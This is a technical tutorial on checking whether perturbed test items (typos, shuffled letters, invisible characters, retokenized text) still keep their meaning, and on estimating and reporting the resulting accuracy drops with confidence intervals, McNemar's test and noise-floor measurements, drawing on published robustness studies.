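Suppose that people check 100 altered items and accept 85. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way of working out which true acceptance rates are compatible with such a result. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ items, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.85$ and $n=100$, this is

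$$\frac{0.869\pm0.073}{1.038}$$

or about 77% to 91%. The share of rejected items could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 23%. With 340 accepted out of 400, the interval shrinks to 81–88%, so it takes four times as many items to halve the uncertainty.

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models perform when their instructions are altered, such as a request to classify a review as positive or negative. Five evaluators compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and judged whether the meaning was the same. The paper reports that the altered instructions were at least 85% acceptable.

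It isn't clear what the 85% is a share of. One passage says at least 85% of subjects found the instructions acceptable, but there were only five subjects, and four would be 80% and five 100%. The caption of the results chart describes the figure as an average over all evaluators and attacks, which is more plausible. A report should give the number of accepted items and the rule for accepting one, as well as the percentage.

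If five people each judge the same 100 instructions, the sample size in the formula is 100, not 500. The extra judgments make the verdict on each instruction more reliable, but they don't add instructions. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which items the tester sampled, not for a badly worded question or unusual raters.

Estimating each type of edit separately requires a large enough sample of each. The evaluators in Zhu and colleagues' study judged 100 instructions from five attacks. If these were evenly divided, there were 20 per attack, and a result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. That range is too wide to distinguish an attack that rarely damages its texts from one that damages a third of them.

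### What the 90% in AdvGLUE means

Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the examples generated by existing attacks either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. No person saw most of those examples, although people often quote the figure as the share of adversarial texts that are invalid.

Wang and colleagues generated altered texts by attacking three classifiers, then applied two automatic filters. The first kept only texts that fooled all three classifiers. For word-level attacks, the second removed texts with more than 15% of their words changed. Five trained raters then answered each remaining item, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four chose the original label. The table shows what happened to the texts, averaged over five word-level attacks. The first five columns of numbers are shares of all generated texts, and the last is calculated from them.

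| Task | Didn't fool all three classifiers | Too many words changed | Raters disagreed | Raters chose a different answer | Kept | Share of items shown to raters that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 68% |
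| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 70% |
| MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither?) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71% |

The automatic filters removed 77 to 85% of the texts before anyone read them. Whether a text fools a second classifier does not affect its validity. An altered review that misleads only one model may be clear to readers, and it would be a good item for testing that model.

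The raters still rejected 53 to 71% of the texts they saw. That rate isn't a fair estimate for the discarded texts either. When three classifiers get an altered text wrong, its correct answer is more likely to have really changed than when only one does, so the first filter probably raised the share of damaged texts. The second filter should have lowered it.

Rejection rates depended heavily on the type of edit. On the sentiment task, raters rejected 22% of the items from TextBugger, an attack that makes typos, and 50 to 65% of those from the other four attacks, which mostly replace words. Raters also rejected typos less often on the other tasks, though they rejected more than half of TextBugger's items on QNLI.

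Some of the rejections would have happened without any alteration. The qualified MNLI raters answered 80.4% of clean items correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about 25% of clean items would have failed the rule that at least four of five raters must give the right answer. For sentiment, where raters were 89.2% accurate, about 9% would have failed. Putting a batch of clean items through the same vote would replace these estimates with a measured baseline.

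Wang and colleagues report a human accuracy of 85 to 92% on the finished benchmark, which they calculated by comparing one randomly chosen rater's answer with the majority. But they kept only items on which at least four of five raters agreed, so the figure should be at least 80% regardless of the items' quality. A new group of raters would give a better test.

### When people write the alterations

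Mozes and colleagues had 43 workers edit 170 film reviews, which might seem safer because people know what the words mean. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and they were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw how confident the classifier was, and the screen highlighted the words the classifier relied on most.

The workers fooled the classifier on 49% of the reviews. Other raters, an average of 3.55 per text, then scored the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5. Mozes and colleagues counted a mean score above 3 as positive and below 3 as negative. By this measure, 58% of the successful human edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 82 to 93% for four automatic attacks on the same reviews.

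When the workers failed to fool the classifier, 90% of their edited reviews kept the original sentiment. They could evidently replace words without doing much damage, and the damage was concentrated in the edits that fooled the classifier. Trying words until a model fails is an adversarial search even when a person does it. The highlighting probably increased the damage by drawing attention to the words that conveyed the sentiment.

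The true rates may be somewhat lower for both people and machines, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average score of exactly 3. Some of these may have been reviews whose sentiment had become impossible to determine.

### Why acceptance rates differ so much

Four of these studies used TextFooler to alter reviews, so readers can compare acceptance rates for a single attack. All the texts in the table had fooled a sentiment classifier.

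| Study | Texts | What raters did | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Whole film reviews | Scored the sentiment; the scores were averaged | 93% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Film and business reviews of up to 50 words | Chose positive or negative | 86% |
| Tonni and colleagues | One-sentence film reviews | Rated closeness to the original, from 1 to 5 | 42% in the two closest grades |
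| Wang and colleagues | One-sentence film reviews that fooled three classifiers | Chose the sentiment; at least four of five had to match the label | 37% of items shown |

Text length probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows, because a longer review contains more statements of the writer's opinion. The gap is larger for other attacks such as BAE, where the original sentiment survived in 82% of texts in the study of whole reviews and 55% in the study of short ones. Averaging the ratings also contributes to the difference, because two careful raters can outweigh a third who misread the text, while the second study counted every answer separately.

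Tonni and colleagues asked raters a more demanding question. They showed each pair of texts side by side with the changed words in colour, which made poor replacements hard to miss. Raters graded one Trustpilot review "very different", the worst of five grades, after TextFooler replaced "china", meaning the country, with "porcelain". If a classifier had been used to judge the review's sentiment, its verdict need not have changed.

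Raters often disagreed about closeness. Three raters graded each of 300 Trustpilot pairs, and all three chose the same grade for only 7% of them. Three grades drawn at random from the study's overall distribution would have matched about 8% of the time. Raters can partly agree on a five-point scale, and they agreed more often on the film reviews (14%), but a single rating of closeness is weak grounds for discarding an item.

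The four-vote rule probably explains little of the low figure in the last row. If each rater were independently right about 86% of the texts, the rule would accept about 85% of them. Selecting texts that fooled three classifiers is a likelier cause. The figure is low even though Wang and colleagues made TextFooler stricter than usual about which synonyms it could use, which should have raised acceptance.

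Raters' English proficiency may matter less, at least for simple tasks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, native speakers identified the original sentiment of 70.7% of altered texts, and people with limited working proficiency 72.4%. The groups differed more on other questions. For example, people with professional proficiency suspected more texts of being altered than native speakers did.

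Before comparing two acceptance rates, a tester needs to know what people judged, whether they saw the originals, how long the texts were and how the researchers selected them. Yang and colleagues kept roughly 99% of their disguised Chinese insults for readability, while Zhu and colleagues report 85% for meaning in their altered English instructions. Because the two rates measure different things, the gap doesn't show that the Chinese insults are safer test items.

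### Bad items behind a good average

A high acceptance rate suggests that a set of items is mostly sound, but individual items can still be faulty. AdvGLUE's published examples include a pair of questions about learning mixed martial arts (MMA), one mentioning age 26 and the other age 24. The pair was correctly labelled "not equivalent", but an automatic paraphrase then turned the first question into "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both now mention the same age. The model answered "equivalent", as most readers probably would, and the benchmark counts this as an error.

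The item evidently passed a vote of five trained raters. They may have read the oddly phrased first question as a statement, or they may have missed the number. Raters who skim a text are likely to overlook the same small detail, so their mistakes aren't independent, and adding raters reduces errors less than the earlier calculation suggests. An automatic comparison of the numbers in the two versions would have flagged this item.

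A damaged item distorts results more when the test uses it many times. Zhu and colleagues altered instructions, each of which applied to a whole dataset, such as a set of 872 film reviews. Their evaluators rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing between them. Suppose a test has ten altered instructions. Nine are acceptable and each lowers accuracy by 2 points, while one is unusable and lowers it by 50. The average drop is 6.8 points, 5 of which come from the unusable instruction. With so few instructions, checking every one makes more sense than relying on a sample.

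Raters may also lack the knowledge that a task requires. If someone can't solve a graduate-level chemistry problem in its original form, their wrong answer to the altered version doesn't show whether the alteration damaged the text. Testers can instead ask people to rewrite the altered question in clean prose without answering it, then check whether they recovered every key word. Most people could restate the clinic question correctly even if they couldn't multiply.

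Asking raters to restate the altered text works less well for technical terms. If an edit turns "hypertension" into "hypotension", a person without medical training may copy the new word and see nothing wrong. A doctor might notice that the new word doesn't fit the rest of the case and recover the original, or might accept the change and give a different answer. For specialist material, the tester needs at least a few raters who could have answered the original question.

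## Finding out whether a failure came from lost information

Having people check a sample shows roughly how many items a perturbation damaged, but not why a model failed on a particular item. Suppose a model answers the clinic question correctly but answers 84 after a script changes "week" to "wxqk". The model may have misread a word it should have recovered, or the word may have been unrecoverable and 84 a reasonable guess.

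A tester should first run both versions of the text a few more times, since some answers change by chance. If the failure persists, four steps can help explain it.

| Step | Result that points to a cause | Result that leaves both causes open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People restore or answer the altered text without seeing the original | They recover the original key words (fragility), or they agree on a different reading (damage) | They can't tell |
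| 2. The tested model, then another model, restores the text | The restored text has the original key words (fragility) | The restoration is wrong or incomplete |
| 3. The tested model gets more room to reason | It now answers correctly (fragility) | It still fails |
| 4. The tester damages equally many words that aren't key words | The model fails here too (fragility) | The model succeeds |

Only the first step can show that an item is damaged. The other three can show that the information survived, or that the noise alone is enough to make the model fail, but a negative result from any of them proves little.

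### Asking people to restore the text

Asking readers to restore the altered text reveals more than asking them to answer the question. A reader who answers 12 to the "wxqk" version could be guessing, but one who writes "3 doses a week" has shown which word they recovered. If most readers independently restore the original key words, the information was still in the text and the model should have found it. If they all write "8 doses" for the version with the changed number, the item is damaged.

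Readers sometimes recover a damaged word without using what is left of it. To check, a tester can show a second group the same sentence with the word blanked out. If this group writes "week" as often as the first, they are relying on the later "4 weeks" and on what clinics usually do. They would probably also have written "week" if the original had said "day", so the item mostly tests whether a model guesses the usual case.

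When human readers can't understand an altered text, the information may still be in it. They may lack the time, patience or vocabulary, and some text that people can't understand is easy for a model.

### When models can read what people barely can

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, used three scripts to alter GSM8K arithmetic questions. The first shuffled the letters within words. The second made four typos in each word by deleting a letter, replacing one, swapping two and inserting one. Both skipped numerals and words of one or two letters. The third added invisible characters after every visible character. The table gives accuracy with every eligible word altered.

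| Model | Original | Letters shuffled | Four typos per word | One invisible character after each visible one | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.6% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 40.7% | 1.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

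One shuffled question begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi nad hfla atht uhmc ethiw refib". In the original, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, and the question asks for the total, which is 3. Zhuo and colleagues call such text almost unreadable to humans, but they didn't test any readers. Many people could probably solve this one as a puzzle. Still, DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points on questions that most people would give up on at normal reading speed.

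Like the swapped letters in Hu and colleagues' tests, shuffling keeps every letter, and it did much less harm than the typos. "Frebi" could be "fiber" or "brief", but the answer depends on "hfla", which can only be "half". The typos removed letters and added wrong ones, turning "world" into "w0adl". DeepSeek-Reasoner's fall to 16.0% is what we would expect if many of those questions had lost their key words, although a model might also handle typos worse for other reasons. Shuffling can also lose information, for example by turning "three" into "there" or "not" into "ton".

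### Asking models to restore the text

The tester should start a new conversation and ask the model only to restore the text, not to answer the question. If the model now writes "week", it could have recovered the word when it answered 84. But asking the model to restore the text also signals that the text is damaged, and that hint alone may have enabled it to recover the word.

*Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested both abilities in eight models, using text with shuffled or reversed letters. The test is based on *typoglycemia*, the popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order. The models answered scrambled GSM8K questions and, in a separate task, restored the questions to their original form. The table gives the results for four of the models, all now old.

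| Model | Answered, original | Restored, shuffled | Answered, shuffled | Restored, reversed | Answered, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.0% | 72.8% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3% | 68.3% | 45.0% | 80.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 93.8% | 82.7% | 95.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo restored about two-thirds of the reversed questions but answered only 6% of them, so in most of its failures the text still contained the information needed to answer. A failed restoration, however, is weak evidence that information was lost. Llama-3.1-70B answered 51.3% of the shuffled questions but restored only 39.5%, so it must have understood some questions that it couldn't write out exactly.

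The tester has to check that a restoration is right, and a judge model can accept wrong ones. Zhuo and colleagues looked at whether Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of each question before solving it, and used the same model to judge that version's correctness. With typos in every eligible word, the judge accepted the clean version in 16% of replies, but only 3% of those replies reached the right answer. The model solves 94% of the original questions, so most of the accepted versions must have been wrong. With one invisible character after each visible one, 93% of the replies with an accepted version were right, as expected if the restorations were correct. A script that compares the restoration's key words with those of the original would be a better judge.

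If the tested model can't restore the text, another model may be able to, but a repair can also lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a script to put typos in 10% of the words in 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, then had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the questions. On GSM8K, rewriting recovered half of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos and none of the accuracy lost to swapped letters. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, rewriting cut accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model changed facts that the questions depended on. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite the GSM8K questions recovered none of the lost accuracy.

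The GSM8K failures have at least two possible explanations. The rewriting models may have been poor at repairing words, or the altered text may no longer have contained the information needed to repair it. The script could alter numerals, and Zhu and colleagues point out that no repair tool can detect such a change if it sees only the altered text.

### Checking for memorized questions

A model that saw a benchmark in training might restore or answer a damaged question from memory. Steps 1 and 2 would then give different results, because the model would succeed where readers who had never seen the question could not. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so memorization may have affected the results on shuffled text.

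The typo results suggest that DeepSeek-Reasoner didn't recognize the questions from their numerals and shortest words alone. Both of Zhuo and colleagues' word-altering scripts left those in place, so a model relying only on them would have done about as well with typos as with shuffled letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 16.0% with typos and 90.4% with shuffled letters, so it must have used the shuffled letters. They may still have helped it recognize a familiar question, which Zhuo and colleagues didn't test for.

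Hu and colleagues' comparison on GSM1k, described earlier, suggests that memory makes a modest difference to the average loss, but their edits were much lighter than shuffling every word. A tester who suspects memory can change the numbers in the original question, work out the new answer, and then apply the same perturbation. A model that replies with the old answer is relying on memory. The tester can also delete the garbled words altogether, and if the model still answers correctly, it didn't need them.

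Accuracy on BoolQ is particularly poor evidence that a model has read the text. In *Mind Scramble*, shuffling the letters reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.3% to 6.5%, but on BoolQ only from 75.7% to 68.7%. The model restored only 17% of the shuffled GSM8K questions, so it is unlikely to have read the BoolQ passages much better. It may have relied on general knowledge, a few recognizable words, or a tendency to answer "yes".

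### Giving the model more room to reason

Reasoning adds no information to the text, so if a model fails when it answers immediately but succeeds when it can reason first, the text contained enough information to answer the question, unless the model guessed correctly or had memorized the answer.

When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a reasoning budget in the test described earlier, the 7.3-point loss from random letters became too small to measure. This is good evidence that most of the loss was fragility, but it comes from one model and only 164 questions. If 7.5% of answers flip between runs, as in their repeat test, a single run of 164 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a few damaged questions could have gone unnoticed.

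Other comparisons show that reasoning doesn't always help. With the letters shuffled in 70% of eligible words, Qwen3-235B scored 88.2% in thinking mode and 76.0% without it. With the letters shuffled in all eligible words, it scored 58.0% in thinking mode and 71.6% without it. The letters were all still there, so lost information can't explain the thinking mode's failures. The model may have lost track or run out of space while deciphering so many words.

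Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-5.4 less robust to typos. When 10% of the words had neighbouring-key typos, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on. They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading further. In arithmetic, a more careful model might also lose more points because it correctly uses a number that a typo has changed. That can't be the main explanation, because the largest difference was on HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a passage continues. There, the loss grew from 6 points to 23 with reasoning on. Some of the difference is probably noise, since each benchmark had only 100 questions.

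### Damaging words that don't matter

In the fourth step, the tester returns to the original item and damages the same number of words in the same way, avoiding the key words. In the clinic question, "clinic" could become "clxnqc". Everything needed for the answer is intact, so if the model fails again, the noise alone must have caused the failure.

Zhu and colleagues ran a version of this test on GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic questions with an irrelevant sentence added to each. A script swapped letters either in the part needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Across four models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant part. The margin of error for the smaller drop includes zero.

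The contrast shows that the location of the damage matters, but not whether the models lost information or merely misread it, since either would do harm at key words. In a related analysis of GSM8K questions that the models had answered correctly before the text was altered, 77% of answers became wrong when a typo hit a numeral, compared with 33% when none did. Many of the questions with altered numerals had probably lost information, even though the paper defines its perturbations as preserving meaning. Some of the other questions may have lost information too, but failures on those are much better candidates for fragility.

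When a model fails only if the edits change key words, a milder edit that leaves the word readable, such as "weeek" for "week", can help show whether the cause is fragility or lost information. If the model still gives the wrong answer of 84, it is fragile.

Damage to irrelevant text may also do more harm than the GSM-IC result suggests. Zhuo and colleagues put a short story about an arcade-game player in front of each question. When every eligible word was shuffled, adding the story cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 40.7% to 1.4%, although the questions were no more damaged than without it. But the story slightly raised accuracy when fewer words were shuffled, and the same table appears to contain a misprint, so the 1.4% needs confirming.

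### Changing the tokens without changing the text

The cleanest controls change the model's input without changing the text a reader sees. This removes no information, so any failure must come from the model.

One way to test whether a failure came from lost information is *retokenization*, which splits the same text into different tokens. A model normally receives "probable" as a single token, but its vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able", and a tester can feed it those two instead. The letters are identical, so no information is lost. The tester needs an open model, or at least an interface that accepts tokens directly.

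Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared retokenization with ordinary typos, mainly on OLMo-2 7B, an open model. For each problem, they split randomly chosen tokens into smaller pieces from the vocabulary, at five rates from 20% to 100%, and made 30 versions at each rate. They ran each version once, always taking the model's most likely next token. The typos either doubled a letter or replaced it with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

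On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the model did worse on retokenized prompts than on prompts with typos. It almost always failed many problems that it could otherwise solve. The losses were smaller on GSM8K, and Qwen3-8B lost very little on HumanEval. So at least one widely used model fails on text that every reader would consider perfect.

The model wrote worse programs from retokenized text even though it could evidently recover nearly all of that text. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues gave it a retokenized passage followed by a normally tokenized copy and measured how well it predicted the copy. Its average prediction loss per token fell from about 2.5 nats (a unit of information) without the earlier passage to about 0.06 with it.

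Subtracting the performance drop caused by retokenization from the drop caused by typos doesn't isolate the effect of lost information. On HumanEval, the result would be negative. The two changes differed in extent, since retokenization could split every token, whereas each typo changed one letter and only in the problem's description. A fairer control would split the correctly spelt word into as many tokens as the misspelt one.

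Larger models seem to lose little accuracy on arithmetic problems when words are split. When Zhuo and colleagues fed Qwen3-30B clean GSM8K questions one character at a time, its accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%. Splitting each word at a random point lowered it to 93.5%, while four typos in 30% of the eligible words lowered it to 48.2%. Broken tokens alone therefore explain little of this model's loss from typos. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% with single-character input, so the control needs to be run on the model under test.

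In another experiment, tokenization changed the result even though the letters were the same. Qwen3-30B scored 3.2% when the script inserted one visible "A" after every character, which was lower than when it inserted two. The tokenizer had been merging each single "A" with its neighbours. When Zhuo and colleagues forced the model to read one character at a time, the anomaly disappeared.

### Inserting characters that nobody can see

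Invisible characters are easier to use with closed models, because the tester only has to edit the text. Zhuo and colleagues used Unicode variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol and are usually invisible after an ordinary letter. With one after each visible character, the clinic question looks the same on screen, but the model receives a long string of single letters separated by selectors.

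Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 10.0%. People would have read the altered questions as easily as the originals, so this drop counts as fragility. When the prompt included one worked example of removing the noise, the model's accuracy rose to 50.8%. A worked example also raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, while a plain instruction to remove the noise raised it to 66.0%.

Some software strips out invisible characters, so a tester should confirm that the characters reached the model. The tester can do this by checking that the reported number of input tokens increased.

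Both controls show that a model can fail when no information is missing, but they don't show that it failed on "wxqk" for the same reason. Even if a model handles invisible characters badly, it may have failed on "wxqk" because the string really was unclear. A model that handles invisible characters well may also be bad at misspellings.

### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also compare its internal state on the original and altered texts. Two studies from 2026 do this in detail. Both locate a disturbance inside the model, which helps explain how the model fails, but neither kind of measurement shows whether the altered text kept its meaning.

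Zhu and colleagues examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. They found that misspelt words attracted a disproportionate share of it, which they call *attention diversion*. However, the size of the diversion predicted the harm poorly. Llama-3.1-8B's attention shifted less on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but its accuracy fell several times as much on GSM8K. In the GSM-IC test, damage to either the relevant or the irrelevant part shifted attention, but only damage to the relevant part did much harm.

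They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the original question into its processing of the altered one, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Restoring only the attention pattern made Llama-3.1-8B worse, with a recovery of −41%. Restoring the embeddings of the original tokens gave +56%, and restoring both gave +71%. The sample was only 100 questions per model, and the results for the other three models varied a good deal, but restoring both always did better than the two separate effects would predict.

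This helps explain why directing attention to a garbled word doesn't repair it. But copying in the original embeddings also restores any information the edit removed. If a script had changed "3" to "8", putting the original "3" back would also restore the answer 12. The same applies to their finding that replacing all the altered tokens with the originals brings accuracy back completely. They infer that the model's reasoning was intact and only its input was damaged, but this is true of both a fragile model and a good model given a damaged question.

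Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, controlled for where an edit falls. They picked random positions in Wikipedia text and replaced the tokens with ones chosen to increase the model's prediction error. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions. In GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the average error was 11.0 for the chosen tokens and 8.5 for the random ones, compared with 3.9 on the original text. The chosen tokens did more harm than the random ones in all six small models tested, and also changed GPT-2's internal states more.

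Matching the positions is good practice, because it shows that the choice of replacement matters as well as its location. But a random token doesn't preserve the meaning any better than a chosen one, so the comparison is between two kinds of damaged text. It is also reasonable for a model to have a high prediction error on nonsense. Typos add another problem, because a misspelt word often takes up more tokens, which moves everything after it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores for typos partly compare different words.

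Jain and colleagues' internal measurements show the limitation most directly. They tracked how far the model's internal state moved from its normal position when they retokenized a prompt or added typos. For both changes, the average shift shrank during training in every layer except the last, where it grew. The overall pattern was the same even though typos may remove information from the text and retokenization does not.

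### Three standards for a valid item

People will still dispute some items after all four steps, often because they disagree about what an item has to preserve. Three standards for this are defensible.

The first standard is that a person can read the text. People write questions for other people, and the answer key records what a person would say. If a model fails where an ordinary reader succeeds, that is enough to show a weakness in the model. A tester can also check this standard directly, without knowing how the script works. Its drawback is that it excuses a model's failures on text that people can't read but other models can. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Llama-3.1-70B were 55 points apart on fully shuffled questions, which is a real difference in ability whether or not people can read the questions.

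The second standard is that the answer is recoverable in principle. It concerns the information itself, so it doesn't depend on how patient or skilled the reader is. Let $x'$ be the altered text and $x$ a possible original. The probability that the original answer was $a$ is

$$P(a\mid x')=\frac{\sum_{x:\,\text{answer}(x)=a}P(x)\,P(x'\mid x)}{\sum_{x}P(x)\,P(x'\mid x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is how plausible $x$ was to begin with and $P(x'\mid x)$ is the chance that the script would turn it into $x'$. An item is valid if nearly all the probability falls on the answer in the key.

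Suppose the script replaces each letter with a random one 20% of the time. It can't have made "wxqk" from "day", which has only three letters. To make it from "week", it had to keep two letters and replace two, and to make it from "hour", it had to replace all four. That makes "week" 0.8² / (0.2/25)², or 10,000, times as likely as "hour", before we consider which word makes more sense. But a model usually has no information about how the script works, and this standard, taken to its limit, would accept text in any code that someone could break.

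The third standard is that real users produce the text. Developers want to know how a model will behave once people use it, and a failure on text that nobody writes may never matter. But some mistakes users make, such as typing a wrong digit, damage the information in the input, and the original answer key can't be used to grade those cases.

| Altered text | Can a person read it? | Is the answer recoverable in principle? | Do real users produce it? |
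|---|---|---|---|
| "3 doses a wxqk" | Doubtful | Yes, if the script only replaces letters | No |
| "8 doses a week", changed from 3 | Yes, but as a different question | No | Yes |
| The robe question with every word shuffled | Slowly, as a puzzle | Yes | No |
| The clinic question with invisible characters | Yes | Yes | Rarely, except to evade filters |

Before reusing an answer key, a tester should check that the original meaning can still be recovered from the altered text, because otherwise the key is wrong. Human readers provide the best practical evidence of this, and a tester who relies on anything beyond what they can read should say so. What users type is a better guide to which perturbations to test than to whether an item is valid. If people do type "5 g" when they mean "5 mg", the test should include that error but give credit to a model that questions the dose.

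## Calculating and reporting the drop in accuracy

Once readers have sorted the perturbed items, the tester can calculate how much accuracy the model lost on the valid ones. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, the model answers 160 correctly in their original form and 136 after perturbation, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, a drop of 12 points. Readers find 150 of the perturbed questions valid and 30 damaged, and disagree about the other 20.

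### Counting broken and fixed items

An item is *broken* if the model answers the original correctly and the perturbed version incorrectly, and *fixed* if the reverse happens. The drop in accuracy is the number of broken items minus the number of fixed items, divided by the number of matched pairs. A net loss of 24 correct answers could mean that 24 items were broken and none fixed, or that 31 were broken and 7 fixed.

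| Readers' verdict | Pairs | Right, original | Right, perturbed | Broken | Fixed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 150 | 120 | 112 | 14 | 6 | 5.3 points |
| Damaged | 30 | 24 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 40 points |
| Disputed | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 points |
| All | 200 | 160 | 136 | 31 | 7 | 12 points |

The damaged items are 15% of the test but account for 6 points of the 12-point drop in accuracy. Valid items account for 4 points and disputed items for 2.

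Altering the text can change many of a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy. In a preview of results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *perturber* reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, even though around 50 answers changed on each model. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, which only a repeat run on the unedited questions could show.

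### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

The usual test for such counts is McNemar's test. It ignores every pair in which the model was right both times or wrong both times, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it, those pairs "carry no information about a difference". If the perturbation broke and fixed items equally often, each remaining pair would be like a coin toss. With $b$ broken and $c$ fixed items, $b$ would then follow a binomial distribution with $b+c$ tosses and a probability of 0.5. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish, uses this exact version. With larger counts, a tester can use an approximation:

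$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

For all 200 pairs, $b$ is 31 and $c$ is 7, so $\chi^2$ is 13.9 and the exact p-value is about 0.0001. For the valid items alone, $b$ is 14 and $c$ is 6, so $\chi^2$ is 2.45 and the exact p-value is about 0.12. The low p-value for the full set came largely from items whose correct answer no longer matched the key.

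The same 5.3-point drop would have been much stronger evidence if the model had gone from right to wrong on 8 valid items and from wrong to right on none, since the p-value would have been 0.008. A report therefore needs to give both counts as well as the difference between them.

A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the model is robust either. An approximate 95% interval for the drop over $n$ pairs is

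$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For the valid items this is 5.3 ± 5.8 points, so the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of 11 points.

Pairing makes the interval narrower because comparing each question with itself removes most of the variation in difficulty between questions. For the full test the margin is 5.8 points, but it would be 8.5 if the tester treated the original and perturbed scores as coming from two unrelated sets of 200 questions.

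Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Hu and colleagues' 17 edits, six benchmarks and five models allow 510 comparisons, and about 25 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no edit had any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below $0.05/m$, the second below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

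### Measuring the noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much the results change when nobody has edited the questions. A tester measures it by scoring the original questions twice. Hu and colleagues' noise floor was the 7.5% mentioned earlier, even though they had set the models to choose the most likely token every time.

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast inference software, the order depends on how many requests are being processed together. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

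The effect can be large in long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9%. In a 32-bit format, it hardly varied. A tester who can't use 32-bit arithmetic can at least keep the hardware and batch size the same for both halves of each pair, although this won't remove all the noise.

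Hu and colleagues describe their 7.5% as a floor that every edit must clear. That is right for the total number of changed answers but not for the drop. Chance breaks and fixes items about equally often, so on average it adds nothing to the drop, but it does make the drop less certain. If a share $f$ of answers flips between two runs on $n$ questions, noise alone will usually move accuracy by no more than

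$$1.96\sqrt{f/n}$$

At $f=0.075$, this is 3.8 points for 200 questions, 1.7 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 5,000. A 2-point drop could therefore be real in a large test.

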